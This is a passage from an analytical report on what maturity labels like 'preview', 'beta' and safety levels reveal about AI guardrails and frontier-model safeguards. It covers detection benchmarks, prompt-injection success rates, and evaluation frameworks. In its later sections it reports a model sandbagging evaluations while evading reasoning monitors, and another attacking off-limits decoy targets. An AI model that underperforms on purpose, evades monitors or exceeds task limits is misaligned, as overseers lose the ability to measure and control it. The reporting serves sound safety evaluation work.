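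On two public datasets, the preview models had F1 scores between 79% and 83%. An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. In Waibl and colleagues' independent test, the smaller model caught 89.0% of harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. A provider could truthfully advertise this model as "44% accurate" or as catching "89% of harmful prompts", and a deployer would need to know the test to interpret either claim.

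OpenAI also said that gpt-oss-safeguard can perform worse than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples, and that it takes a lot of time and computing power to run. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its own Safety Reasoner should examine.

Deployers therefore got more evidence about this preview than providers sometimes give when announcing a finished product. In May 2026, for example, Snowflake (2026), a data company, announced that its guardrails against prompt injection and jailbreaks were generally available for two more of its AI products. It said the guardrails "detect and neutralize" such attacks, but its announcement gave no detection rate.

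Nolan (2025) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI's new safety tools* that some outside experts feared gpt-oss-safeguard would give companies a false sense of security. They were worried about OpenAI letting anyone download the models, not about the word "preview". David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, expected this to make it easier to develop ways around the classifiers. An attacker with a copy can try huge numbers of prompts in private until one gets through. Fixed benchmarks overstate protection against attackers who adapt, because the test prompts don't change in response to the guardrail.

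Some of the experts Nolan interviewed saw value in the release. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute argued that sharing defences leads to stronger ones in the long term, despite some short-term pain. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expected determined attackers to succeed anyway, and mentioned a method that had got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time, but he still thought the release worthwhile because the models could stop less determined people. On that view, a bank could reasonably use gpt-oss-safeguard against casual misuse, but would be relying on it too much if it dropped its other defences against skilled attackers.

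### Do finished guardrails outperform previews?

Answering this would require tests that include both kinds of product. Waibl and colleagues come closest, having compared 33 systems from 17 developers and tested 24 of them on 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. No author works for a guardrail vendor.

The most direct comparison in the results is between two OpenAI products. The research preview, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, caught 89.0% of the harmful prompts with a false positive rate of 0.0%. OpenAI's established moderation service, omni-moderation, caught 74.1% with a false positive rate of 2.3%. The preview did better on both measures but was slower, taking about half a second per prompt compared with a third of a second.

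Microsoft's text filter in Azure AI Content Safety, the service behind UiPath's guardrail, did even worse, catching 52.9%, although Microsoft does not mark its standard harm categories as a preview. Waibl and colleagues treat this figure as only indicative because they ran the test once. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Microsoft because its filter covers only four kinds of harm, while the benchmark has 11 categories, including privacy violations and cyberattacks. The filter may be working as intended when it ignores a request to hack a camera, but a deployer who assumed it covered all harm would have a serious gap in protection.

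These results show that a finished product can do worse than a preview on the same test, but not whether finished products are better on average. Waibl and colleagues group systems by type, not by release stage, and many of the systems are downloadable models or general-purpose chat models whose developers may never have labeled them "preview" or "generally available". The products also differ in size, purpose and age, so a difference between two products' scores could have many causes. A better test would measure each guardrail before and after it left preview. Outsiders would find that difficult on AWS, whose terms keep customers' beta results confidential.

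Other comparisons from 2026 don't fill the gap. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tested guardrails on 7,232 prompts, but it also didn't group the guardrails by release stage. NVIDIA was a partner in the project and had its own guardrail models in the test, although Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently. The benchmark's largest dataset consists of real user prompts, of which about 7% are toxic. That share is closer to ordinary traffic than a half-and-half sample, but still about 70 times the attack rate in the bank example. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, by Red Hat's Geada, Misiura and Cyril (2026), compared the company's own guardrails with a decision model called Jev on safety performance, cost and speed.

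A single ranking would be hard to interpret in any case, because the same guardrail can do well on one task and badly on another. Waibl and colleagues tested Lakera Guard, a commercial product, on three:

| Task for Lakera Guard | Share of harmful items caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful prompts | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| Detecting prompt injection | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Detecting jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |

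Lakera Guard caught more jailbreaks than any other system, but it also flagged about four in five harmless prompts in the jailbreak test. Many of those prompts were innocent requests phrased like jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues counted them as harmless, but a deployer might prefer to block anything that looks like an attack. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails that handle several types of media, also warns that a guardrail can get a high safety score by flagging indiscriminately.

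In Mozilla.ai's comparison, a detector called Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks hidden in emails but only 2% of those hidden in tables. Performance also varies by language. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, using a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. On general prompts, the models scored 5.7 points lower on average in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, and Llama Guard 4 fell from 92.6 to 84.6.

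Some of the variation comes from the deployer's choices. Qwen3Guard, the top system in Waibl and colleagues' test of harmful prompts, can label a prompt "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. It caught 94.9% of harmful prompts when the researchers counted "controversial" as harmful, and would have caught 82.3% otherwise. A provider that wanted its label to show how well a safeguard works would have to specify the task, language and settings.

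Version numbers are no easier to interpret. Mozilla.ai tested two versions of a detector from ProtectAI. The first caught 2% of the attacks in emails and the second caught 58%, but the second still caught only 4% of the attacks in tables.

Oracle uses version numbers for a more limited purpose. With *Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI* (2026), it began letting customers choose a numbered version of its guardrails. The number identifies how the protections behave as well as the software around them. It doesn't indicate how many attacks the guardrail will stop, but a bank that has tested version 1.0.0 on its own conversations can keep using that version until it has tested the next one.

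## How do AI developers state the readiness of evaluations and of their own models' safeguards?

AI developers put maturity labels on software, and also on the tests they run on their own models and their policies for responding to the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), for example, set out how the company would test its models for catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and which results would stop a release.

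### A safety policy in beta

OpenAI planned to rate each model twice, without its safeguards and with them, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. It would release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and would stop developing a model if that rating was critical.

OpenAI never explained what "Beta" meant in the title of its Preparedness Framework (Beta), and nothing in the document relaxed its limits on developing and deploying models while the label lasted. The basis for those limits was uncertain, though. OpenAI called its own thresholds "speculative", and its sample scorecard had "X%" in place of test results. A cloud company uses "beta" to withhold promises, but OpenAI used it while making promises and warning that it might change the thresholds.

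Two commentators who follow AI safety closely took the "beta" label on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as a sign that the framework would change. On the day of publication, Stein-Perlman (2023) wrote in *OpenAI* that it was "not done, so it's too early to celebrate". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was happy that it was "beta and open to revision".

OpenAI dropped the beta label 16 months later. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is marked "Version 2", and none of the 12 entries in the change log mentions the end of the beta. By then OpenAI had published findings under the framework for at least six releases, including GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5, according to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI still calls the policy a "living document", as it did during the beta.

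Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (PF) is stricter than the beta in some places and looser in others. OpenAI now requires a report on how well each safeguard works before it releases a model with high capability. But the beta promised that independent third parties would audit the evaluations, while Version 2 promises outside testing only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. OpenAI also gave lower priority to safety drills, which it had planned to hold at least once a year. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible, but objects that OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that a safeguard works, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

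According to the change log, OpenAI planned during the beta to check its safeguards by rerunning the same capability tests on the protected model. In 2025 it called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with separate tests of each safeguard. The problem was probably that a model can refuse every question in a standard test and still give harmful answers to a determined attacker. Anyone who had treated the ratings of protected models as a measure of protection was relying on a method that OpenAI later dropped. The mistake may not have mattered much at the time, because OpenAI said that none of its models up to then could have posed a severe risk even without safeguards.

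### Safeguards switched on as a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these protections, but its policy requires them unless it can show that a model is far enough below the danger threshold. It said it might remove or adjust them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing the protections before it had a model that required them.

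OpenAI took the same approach that summer with ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, says the company was treating the main reasoning model as "High" in biology and chemistry although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

A developer may make such an announcement because of a small chance that a model has crossed the threshold, but readers can easily mistake it for a finding that the model is dangerous. If the developer switches on the safeguards whenever it sees a 10% chance, about nine in ten models right at that limit won't have crossed the threshold. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was "slightly confused" about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic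 was treating as if it had.

Others can also drop this difference when they summarise an announcement. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" its three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, wrote on its blog that all three were "rated High". These two examples can't show how common the mistake is.

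Anthropic claimed only limited protection from its ASL-3 deployment measures, so concluding that the model must now be well protected would be the opposite mistake. It aimed the measures at weapons-related tasks, and mainly at "universal" jailbreaks, which are attacks that reliably get long chains of dangerous instructions out of a model. It did not aim to stop narrower jailbreaks or misuse unrelated to these weapons, and it expected people to find new jailbreaks. It said early tests suggested that its classifiers could "substantially" reduce successful attacks, but gave no rate in the announcement.

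Suppose a bank builds its chatbot on Claude Opus 4, and a fraudster talks the chatbot into revealing another customer's balance. The ASL-3 safeguards have almost nothing to do with that attack. If the bank had read "released under ASL-3" as a general safety grade and dropped its own filter, it would have relied too much on safeguards that were working as designed.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

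OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached "Critical", the top level in its framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

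The finding depended partly on who ran which tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in the company's own expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. It also reports that Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The results don't contradict each other because the targets were different, but a developer with only Irregular's results might have stayed at "cannot rule out".

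Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI said that it had paused some training for two weeks, was still holding back its largest planned run, and still had to revise the framework. Two weeks after that statement, it declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release.

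That phrase is OpenAI's version of "production ready". An internal advisory group reviews a report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide. OpenAI published only a summary of the report on Astra because the full version contains details that could help attackers. That is a fair reason, but it means outsiders can't check how much protection OpenAI counted as sufficient.

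OpenAI published some of the evidence. In its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals. OpenAI also runs classifiers that can block a request and monitors that can stop a task, so the complete system probably lets through less than 8.5% of the requests, but a deployer can't tell how much less.

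### A benchmark that came with a warning

When MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks, released version 0.5 of its safety benchmark in April 2024, it told people not to use it to assess the safety of AI systems. MLCommons had identified 13 categories of hazard but had written tests for only seven. It released this version to show its approach and invite comments.

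In December 2024, MLCommons released version 1.0 of its benchmark under the name AILuminate and began giving systems grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". To earn "Excellent", a system must give unacceptable answers to fewer than 0.1% of the prompts. The lower grades depend on comparison with a reference built from smaller, openly available models. "Very Good" means less than half as many unacceptable answers as the reference, and "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times as many.

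If the reference failed on 2% of prompts, a "Very Good" system could fail on anything from 0.1% to just under 1%, or between 10 and almost 100 of 10,000 hostile prompts. A provider could accurately quote the grade alone, but its customers would need the reference's failure rate to interpret it. They would also need to know that version 1.0 tested single questions and answers, while many attackers work over several turns.

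MLCommons explicitly limited the use of the unfinished version of its test, then introduced one-word grades in version 1.0. It had good reasons for the change, since buyers want to compare products and version 1.0 was a much better test. But a grade fits easily into an advertisement and is easier than a warning to quote without its conditions.

### Previews with figures and releases without them

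In August 2025, Anthropic offered a browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to 1,000 subscribers as a research preview and gave deployers test results, which are more useful than a label. The agent reads web pages and clicks on things for the user, so an attacker can try to control it by hiding instructions in a page, an attack called prompt injection. Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them.

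From those two numbers, a deployer can work out that the safeguards stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and that about one in nine of all attacks still succeeded. That is a strong reason not to give the agent access to a bank account. The word "preview" alone would also have justified caution, but it wouldn't have shown how much was needed. Anthropic chose the attacks itself, and 123 cases is a small sample, so the success rate for real attackers could be quite different. Even so, this preview, like gpt-oss-safeguard, came with more evidence than some finished guardrails do.

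A change of release stage can reveal little about a model's safeguards, as GPT-5.6 shows. In June 2026, OpenAI released the models as a "limited preview" for a small group of trusted partners because the US government requested it, not because OpenAI considered the safeguards unfinished. OpenAI said it had put safeguards in place "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The full release in July gave many more people access, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards with the same sentence.

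The detailed results were more mixed than that sentence suggests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that direct attacks through the chat rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A bank whose chatbot only answers questions would care mostly about direct attacks, while one whose chatbot reads incoming emails would care about attacks through outside content.

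For Astra, readers got different amounts of information depending on which of OpenAI's pages they opened. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company described the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol and gave no figure. The system card has several:

| Test of attacks hidden in outside content | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacks: share resisted | 96.23% | 99.79% |
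| Gray Swan's attacks: chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The second row is the better guide for the bank, because an attacker can keep sending emails. A deployer who saw only the first row might think the problem was almost solved. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, counted a scenario as a failure if any of 15 attempts succeeded. If Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts and each attempt were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's figure is nearly three times as high, probably because its attacks were harder.

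On September 9, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI also expanded its discussion of what the tests could not establish. In one test, it gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted off-limits decoy targets in the surrounding computer systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI rightly warned that this result does not show Astra would respect every limit elsewhere, because the test covered only two planted services in an unusual situation. A deployer who read the card only on launch day would have missed the expanded discussion.

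### What an evaluation takes for granted

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that almost any claim of safety based on an evaluation depends on assumptions that the developer hasn't stated. To conclude that a model is safe because it failed a test of dangerous skills, a developer has to assume three things:

1. The testers have thought of every way in which the model could cause serious harm.
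2. A model that fails the test task would also fail the real one. This breaks down if there is another route to the harm that doesn't need the tested skill.
3. The testers got the model to perform as well as it can. Otherwise it may have failed because they used poor prompts or tools, or because it underperformed on purpose.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, if the testers know at least as much as the attackers. They are much less hopeful about models that cause harm on their own, because a model might find a way to cause harm that no human had considered. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for testers to catch them.

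The Astra results give some support to the worry about the third assumption. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on evaluations without being caught, the model could evade the monitors that read its reasoning. Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI found no sign that it was less inclined than its predecessor to respect safety limits. Still, the result makes it harder to treat a low score as proof that a model lacks a skill. OpenAI had partly conceded this in its 2025 framework, which described any single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound.

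Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, justify them and submit them to outside experts. They say development of a high-risk system should stop if the justification is inadequate. This rule is demanding because they also believe that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions.

The developers argue that waiting for the science to mature would leave the public knowing less. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after forming them, and said that the public and security researchers should know about a possible shift in capabilities. Anthropic argued that acting early let it test and refine its protections before it needed them, and hoped that its report would help other companies. If either company had waited until it was certain, outsiders would have had less time to prepare.

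The two sides disagree less than it seems. Barnett and Thiergart also want developers to run evaluations whose assumptions they can't yet justify, because the results are informative, but they object to using the results to argue that a system is safe. By that standard, a developer can easily justify saying "We could not rule out Critical capability", because the claim is so weak. To justify saying "Our safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk", the developer would also have to state what it assumed about attackers and how much remaining risk it accepts.

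### Outside ratings of the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

The part of the assessment closest to readiness claims covers how companies analyse and evaluate risk, including how much risk they will accept and what evidence would show that they are within that limit. The median score on this part was 17%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would still have scored only 39%, the lowest such score of the four parts, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries,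 while methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI are still being developed.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" is similarly vague. The company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm would be low enough.

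These scores need some caution too. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what the companies do, so a company with a low score might have excellent safeguards. Scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria follow a risk management scheme that one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped to propose. The researchers say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

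Companies also have a reason to stay vague. California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million for large developers that violate their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A regulator could test a developer's promise to stop 99% of a defined set of attacks, but would find it much harder to show that the developer had broken a promise to minimise risk "sufficiently".

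## What do software developers do with components labelled unfinished?

Software developers often build on components that their makers call unfinished, including in products that many people depend on. The best evidence comes from open-source software, where packages (bundles of reusable code) publicly list the other packages they need, so researchers can count which ones developers chose. These records cover programming tools, not guardrails, and don't show why developers made their choices. Studies of AI developers are closer to the subject of guardrails but have much smaller samples.

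### Unstable features in Rust

Large projects such as Android and Linux use the programming language Rust, partly for its security. New features of its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, start out as "unstable". To use one, a developer has to install the "nightly" version of the compiler and add a line of code that names the feature.

*Demystifying Compiler Unstable Feature Usage and Impacts in the Rust Ecosystem* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined all 592,183 package versions in Rust's public registry in August 2022 and found that 12% used unstable features. Of those versions, 90% used at least one feature that Rust still had not made stable, and about 30% used one that the newest compiler no longer supported, so they would not compile with it.

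Many more packages got unstable features from their dependencies, the other packages they need to work. Counting these, Li and colleagues estimated that unstable features affected up to 44% of all package versions. From their figures, about 72% of the affected versions did not turn on any unstable feature themselves. The 44% is an upper limit because some packages turn on an unstable feature only under certain settings. Counting only features that are on by default, 19% of versions got unstable features from their dependencies. One release of the package redox_syscall stopped 41,750 other package versions from compiling.

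Li and colleagues write that developers are usually unaware of the unstable features they inherit. They did not survey developers, but the claim is plausible because nobody has to approve an inherited feature and the compiler gives only an error message when one disappears.

The registry contains abandoned and trivial packages, and a package with many releases is counted many times. But the researchers also found unstable features in the main code of Android, Linux and Firefox, whose developers have strong reasons to care about reliability.

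The "stable" status wasn't a guarantee either. Rust's developers marked a feature called error_type_id stable in version 1.34.0 of the compiler, then marked it unstable again after someone found that it could break the language's protections against memory errors.

### Packages that stay below version 1.0

Under semantic versioning, a common convention for numbering releases, a version below 1.0 is in initial development and "anything may change at any time". OpenAI's Guardrails library, at version 0.2.1, is one example. *Lost in Zero Space* (Decan and Mens, 2021) studied how developers treat such packages, using data on about 1.6 million packages from four registries at the end of 2019. The last column of the table is derived from the paper's figures.

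| Registry and language | Packages still below 1.0 | Packages with dependencies that rely on at least one below 1.0 | The same, among packages that are themselves at 1.0 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo (Rust) | 92% | 89% | 83% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 43% | 44% | 36% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 76% | 22% | 19% |
| Packagist (PHP) | about 30% | 13% | 8% |

Many developers therefore gave their own package a version number of 1.0 or higher, which suggests it is finished, while building it on packages below 1.0. In Cargo this was nearly unavoidable, since only 8% of packages had reached 1.0. The high rate there reflects which packages were available more than how developers felt about the risk. In RubyGems, about three quarters of packages were below 1.0, but only 22% of packages with dependencies relied on one. Ruby developers may have been avoiding low version numbers, or the most useful packages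 may have been older.

Decan and Mens also compared packages by how many others depended on them. Packages at 1.0 or above had more dependents on average than those below 1.0. In Cargo, for example, the averages were 10.7 and 4.6. But the typical package in either group had just one dependent, and Decan and Mens judged the overall difference negligible.

Version numbers partly reflect the default settings of developers' tools. In 2014, npm changed its setup tool to number new packages 1.0.0 instead of 0.1.0. The share of npm packages below 1.0 then fell from 85.5% to 42.5% in less than six years. The share of new packages that started at 1.0.0 rose from 6.9% in 2013 to 40.8% in 2019. Decan and Mens found nothing to suggest that the packages had become more mature. The JavaScript package style-loader stayed below 1.0 for seven years and 54 releases, although more than 10,000 packages depend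 on it.

Developers do see a low version number as a warning when asked about it. In December 2020, Decan and Mens ran a poll on Twitter and LinkedIn asking whether people would trust a package with a version such as 0.5.1. Of 102 respondents, 64% said they would refuse to use it, use it only if they had no alternative, or check it first. The poll was small and people chose to take part. Its results don't necessarily conflict with the registry data, because the registry records an adoption the same way whether or not the developer checked the package first.

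Update settings are similarly ambiguous. Between 74% (npm) and 97% (Cargo) of dependencies on packages below 1.0 let the package manager install small fixes automatically, although semantic versioning allows any of those updates to break something. Developers may have trusted the packages' maintainers, or they may have used the registry's standard notation, which permits small fixes, without thinking about it.

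### How web services mark previews

A deployer usually reaches a hosted guardrail through a web API, an interface that programs call over the internet. In *An empirical study of Web API versioning practices*, Serbout and Pautasso traced the histories of 7,114 web APIs whose descriptions developers had published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They searched the version names for six kinds of preview tag: "develop", "snapshot", "preview", "alpha", "beta" and "release candidate".

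Only 535 of the APIs, or 7.5%, had such a tag at any point, and 202 had both preview and stable releases. About three quarters of the tagged revisions were marked "beta". Clients of the other 92.5% of APIs couldn't conclude much from the absence of a maturity label.

The tags were somewhat informative where providers used them. Preview releases came 9.3 days apart on average and stable releases 18.2 days apart, so a client of a preview could expect changes about twice as often. Serbout and Pautasso studied only the providers' descriptions, so their results don't show whether clients noticed the tags or whether the preview services worked less well.

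### Why Kubernetes turned new beta interfaces off

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across groups of machines. Its features move from alpha to beta to general availability. For years, the project kept alpha features off by default but turned beta interfaces on, even though its documentation advised against using them in production.

Kubernetes' *Moving Forward From Beta* (2020) explained that companies that wanted a feature had good reason to help get it to beta, because customers could then use it, but much less reason to work on it after that. The project responded with a deadline. Under *KEP-1635*, one of its formal proposals, a beta interface had nine months to become generally available or be replaced by a new beta. Otherwise the project would announce plans to remove it.

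A later Kubernetes proposal, *KEP-3136*, addressed whether beta interfaces should be on by default. It cites a survey in which over 90% of cluster administrators left them on in production. The proposal doesn't give the number of respondents, and some of those administrators may have had no software that used the interfaces. But when the project removed some old beta interfaces, it found that people depended on them.

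Kubernetes changed its default in version 1.24 so that new beta interfaces stay off until an administrator turns them on. It did this because beta interfaces exposed users to bugs, users were certain to face extra work when the stable version arrived, and other software could come to depend on unfinished designs. Existing beta interfaces stayed on, including any new beta versions of them, so that running systems would not break. The project expected people to adopt beta features more slowly and called this "a good thing".

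The same survey found that over 30% of administrators had turned on alpha features in at least some production clusters. These features have to be turned on deliberately, so a sizeable minority will use very immature software when they want what it offers. The gap between 90% and 30% suggests that the default matters a great deal, but alpha features are also less useful, so fewer people would want them whatever the default.

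The change applied to new interfaces but not to new features of existing ones, which were still enabled by default at beta. In *What if we eliminate the beta stage for new features?*, David Eads (2024) proposed on the project's mailing list that Kubernetes drop the stage, because "Our beta is simply GA by a different name". Tim Hockin of Google agreed that people will use whatever is on by default. He wrote that some know it is beta, while others copy a configuration from the internet or install a finished product that uses beta interfaces internally.

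Brendan Burns of Microsoft disagreed in the same discussion, arguing that removing the label would take away information users rely on. Many large companies forbid beta interfaces, he said, and many other users wait until a feature has been in use for a while. Another participant asked Burns for data and said that, in his experience, nobody really cares about the word "beta". Neither side had measurements. They may both be right about different customers, since a company can ban anything with "beta" in its name without its developers having to think about what the word means.

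Even Kubernetes maintainers disagreed about what "beta" meant. One described it as already good enough for production, with general availability adding only the confidence gained from experience. A user who treated a Kubernetes beta as production-ready would have shared that maintainer's view, although it contradicted the documentation.

In 2025 the Kubernetes project tightened its rules again. *KEP-5241* (2025) calls it "unrealistic to expect everyone to understand the graduation stages" and requires developers to complete a feature, including its security work and testing, before turning it on by default. The project now relies less on the label. It makes people opt in to new beta interfaces (a kind of technical gate) and tries to make whatever is on by default trustworthy.

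### What AI developers check

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) is a study of people who build software on pre-trained models, meaning models someone else has trained. The researchers interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86 and analysed 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. They recruited most of the interviewees through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and five through their own contacts.

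The interviewees described much more testing late in development than checking at the start:

| Practice | Interviewees who described it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Testing the model for failures | 14 |
| Building a set of test cases | 10 |
| Relying on a company's reputation for preventing failures | 8 |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 7 |
| Monitoring inputs and outputs after release | 7 |
| Reviewing published information about the model | 5 |
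| Reviewing the content of datasets | 3 |

Half of the interviewees relied on the supplier's reputation, and fewer than a third reviewed information about the model, such as research papers and benchmark results. One said that many people choose Meta's models, and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". The interviews were open-ended, so some developers may have reviewed such information without mentioning it. The counts can't be checked against the survey, because Gao and colleagues report no survey scores for relying on reputation, reviewing model information, or filtering.

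Interviewees also meant different things by "testing". One picked some questions at random and checked whether the model gave safe answers. Others combined automatic scoring with human review. A deployer's claim to have tested a model is therefore about as hard to interpret as a provider's.

In the survey, respondents rated how often they used each practice on a scale from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 (a critical task). Testing for problems with the model's own behaviour, such as biased or false output, averaged 3.22, while testing for misuse averaged 2.94. About 27% gave misuse testing a low priority, compared with 16% for model behaviour. Jailbreak filters are meant to stop misuse, so developers may be testing less for the problem they most depend on guardrails to prevent.

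Respondents agreed that poor documentation was a problem, with an average score of 4.26 out of 5, the same as for staff shortages and higher than for any other difficulty. They complained that records of how models and datasets had been tested for failures were incomplete or missing. Most respondents (85%) also agreed that suitable evaluations and benchmarks were lacking, and one interviewee said that public benchmarks often don't match the task. A developer who can't find relevant test results has little except the supplier's name to judge a component by, so some of the reliance on reputation may be reasonable.

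A further 64% agreed that preventing failures costs accuracy or speed. That gives developers a reason to leave out a guardrail whatever its label.

The incident reports suggest that survey respondents underrate one concern. About 31% of the reports involved irresponsible or unintended use, which included relying too much on a system's output, such as dismissing employees without human review. Respondents rated this concern the least important of the eight listed, though the gap was small (4.21 out of 5, compared with 4.56 for the highest). People choose which incidents to report, so the 31% is not an estimate of how often such failures happen.

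The survey is a limited guide to professional practice. Gao and colleagues recruited respondents from Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and about half had built no more than five AI products. The answers are also self-reported. The study has no findings on maturity labels, so it can't show whether a developer who relies on reputation would pay attention to the word "preview" on a model or filter.

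### Safeguards that people recommend but rarely test

Evidence from AI-assisted programming suggests that developers get plenty of advice about safeguards but few results. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and industry sources on vibe coding, in which people program by describing what they want to a language model. The safeguards in these sources protect against bad generated code rather than filtering a model's inputs and outputs. They include automated tests, human review and sandboxes (closed environments where code can run without damaging anything else).

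The researchers recorded 272 mentions of safeguards in the sources, of which 149 were recommendations, 85 described a safeguard in use and 38 evaluated one. Sixteen of the evaluations found a benefit, eight found a partial benefit or a benefit with a drawback, and four found that the safeguard failed or left the problem in place. The other ten gave no separate result for the safeguard. Some of the positive results are hard to interpret because the evaluators tested a whole tool, and the safeguard was only one part of it.

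Twenty-two of the evaluations covered automated tests and similar checks, 15 covered human review and one covered sandboxes. None covered advice on when to avoid this way of programming. In one of the failures, code passed its functional tests but had security problems.

These figures count mentions in publications, not developers, so they don't mean that 14% of teams test their safeguards. Siddeeq and colleagues show that a developer who looked for advice in 2026 would have found a recommendation about four times as often as a test result. The study of security staff described earlier found a similar gap between what people recommend and what they use.

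### Why developers use unfinished components

A developer who builds on a beta component may not have seen the label, may have read it as a warning only about interface changes, or may have understood the risk and accepted it. A list of dependencies looks the same in all three cases. Some of the evidence can still distinguish them, because developers had to take different steps to get the component.

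The clearest case of developers probably missing the label is that of packages that inherited unstable features, since their developers never had to open the code containing it. Some administrators who left Kubernetes beta features on probably missed the label too, but the survey doesn't distinguish them from those who knew and didn't mind. A bank that buys a finished chatbot platform containing a preview filter is in much the same position as a developer whose Rust package inherited an unstable feature.

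Developers who used an unstable Rust feature directly had to choose the nightly compiler and name the feature, and administrators who used alpha features in Kubernetes had to turn them on. Most of them must have known that the software was unfinished, but the people at risk did not always know. Jordan Liggitt, another participant in the Kubernetes discussion, observed that shared deployment tools often enable unstable features for all their users, so that whatever a user submits will work.

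These studies can't show how many developers read the label as being only about interfaces, because such a developer would behave exactly like one who understood every risk and accepted it. That reading is correct for version numbers, which semantic versioning defines by changes to the interface. Developers who learned the convention from ordinary libraries could easily apply it to a "preview" guardrail and assume that the detection already works and only the commands might change. Decan and Mens asked whether people would trust a low version number but not what they feared would go wrong, so their poll doesn't show how common this reading is either.

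### When a beta component is a sound choice

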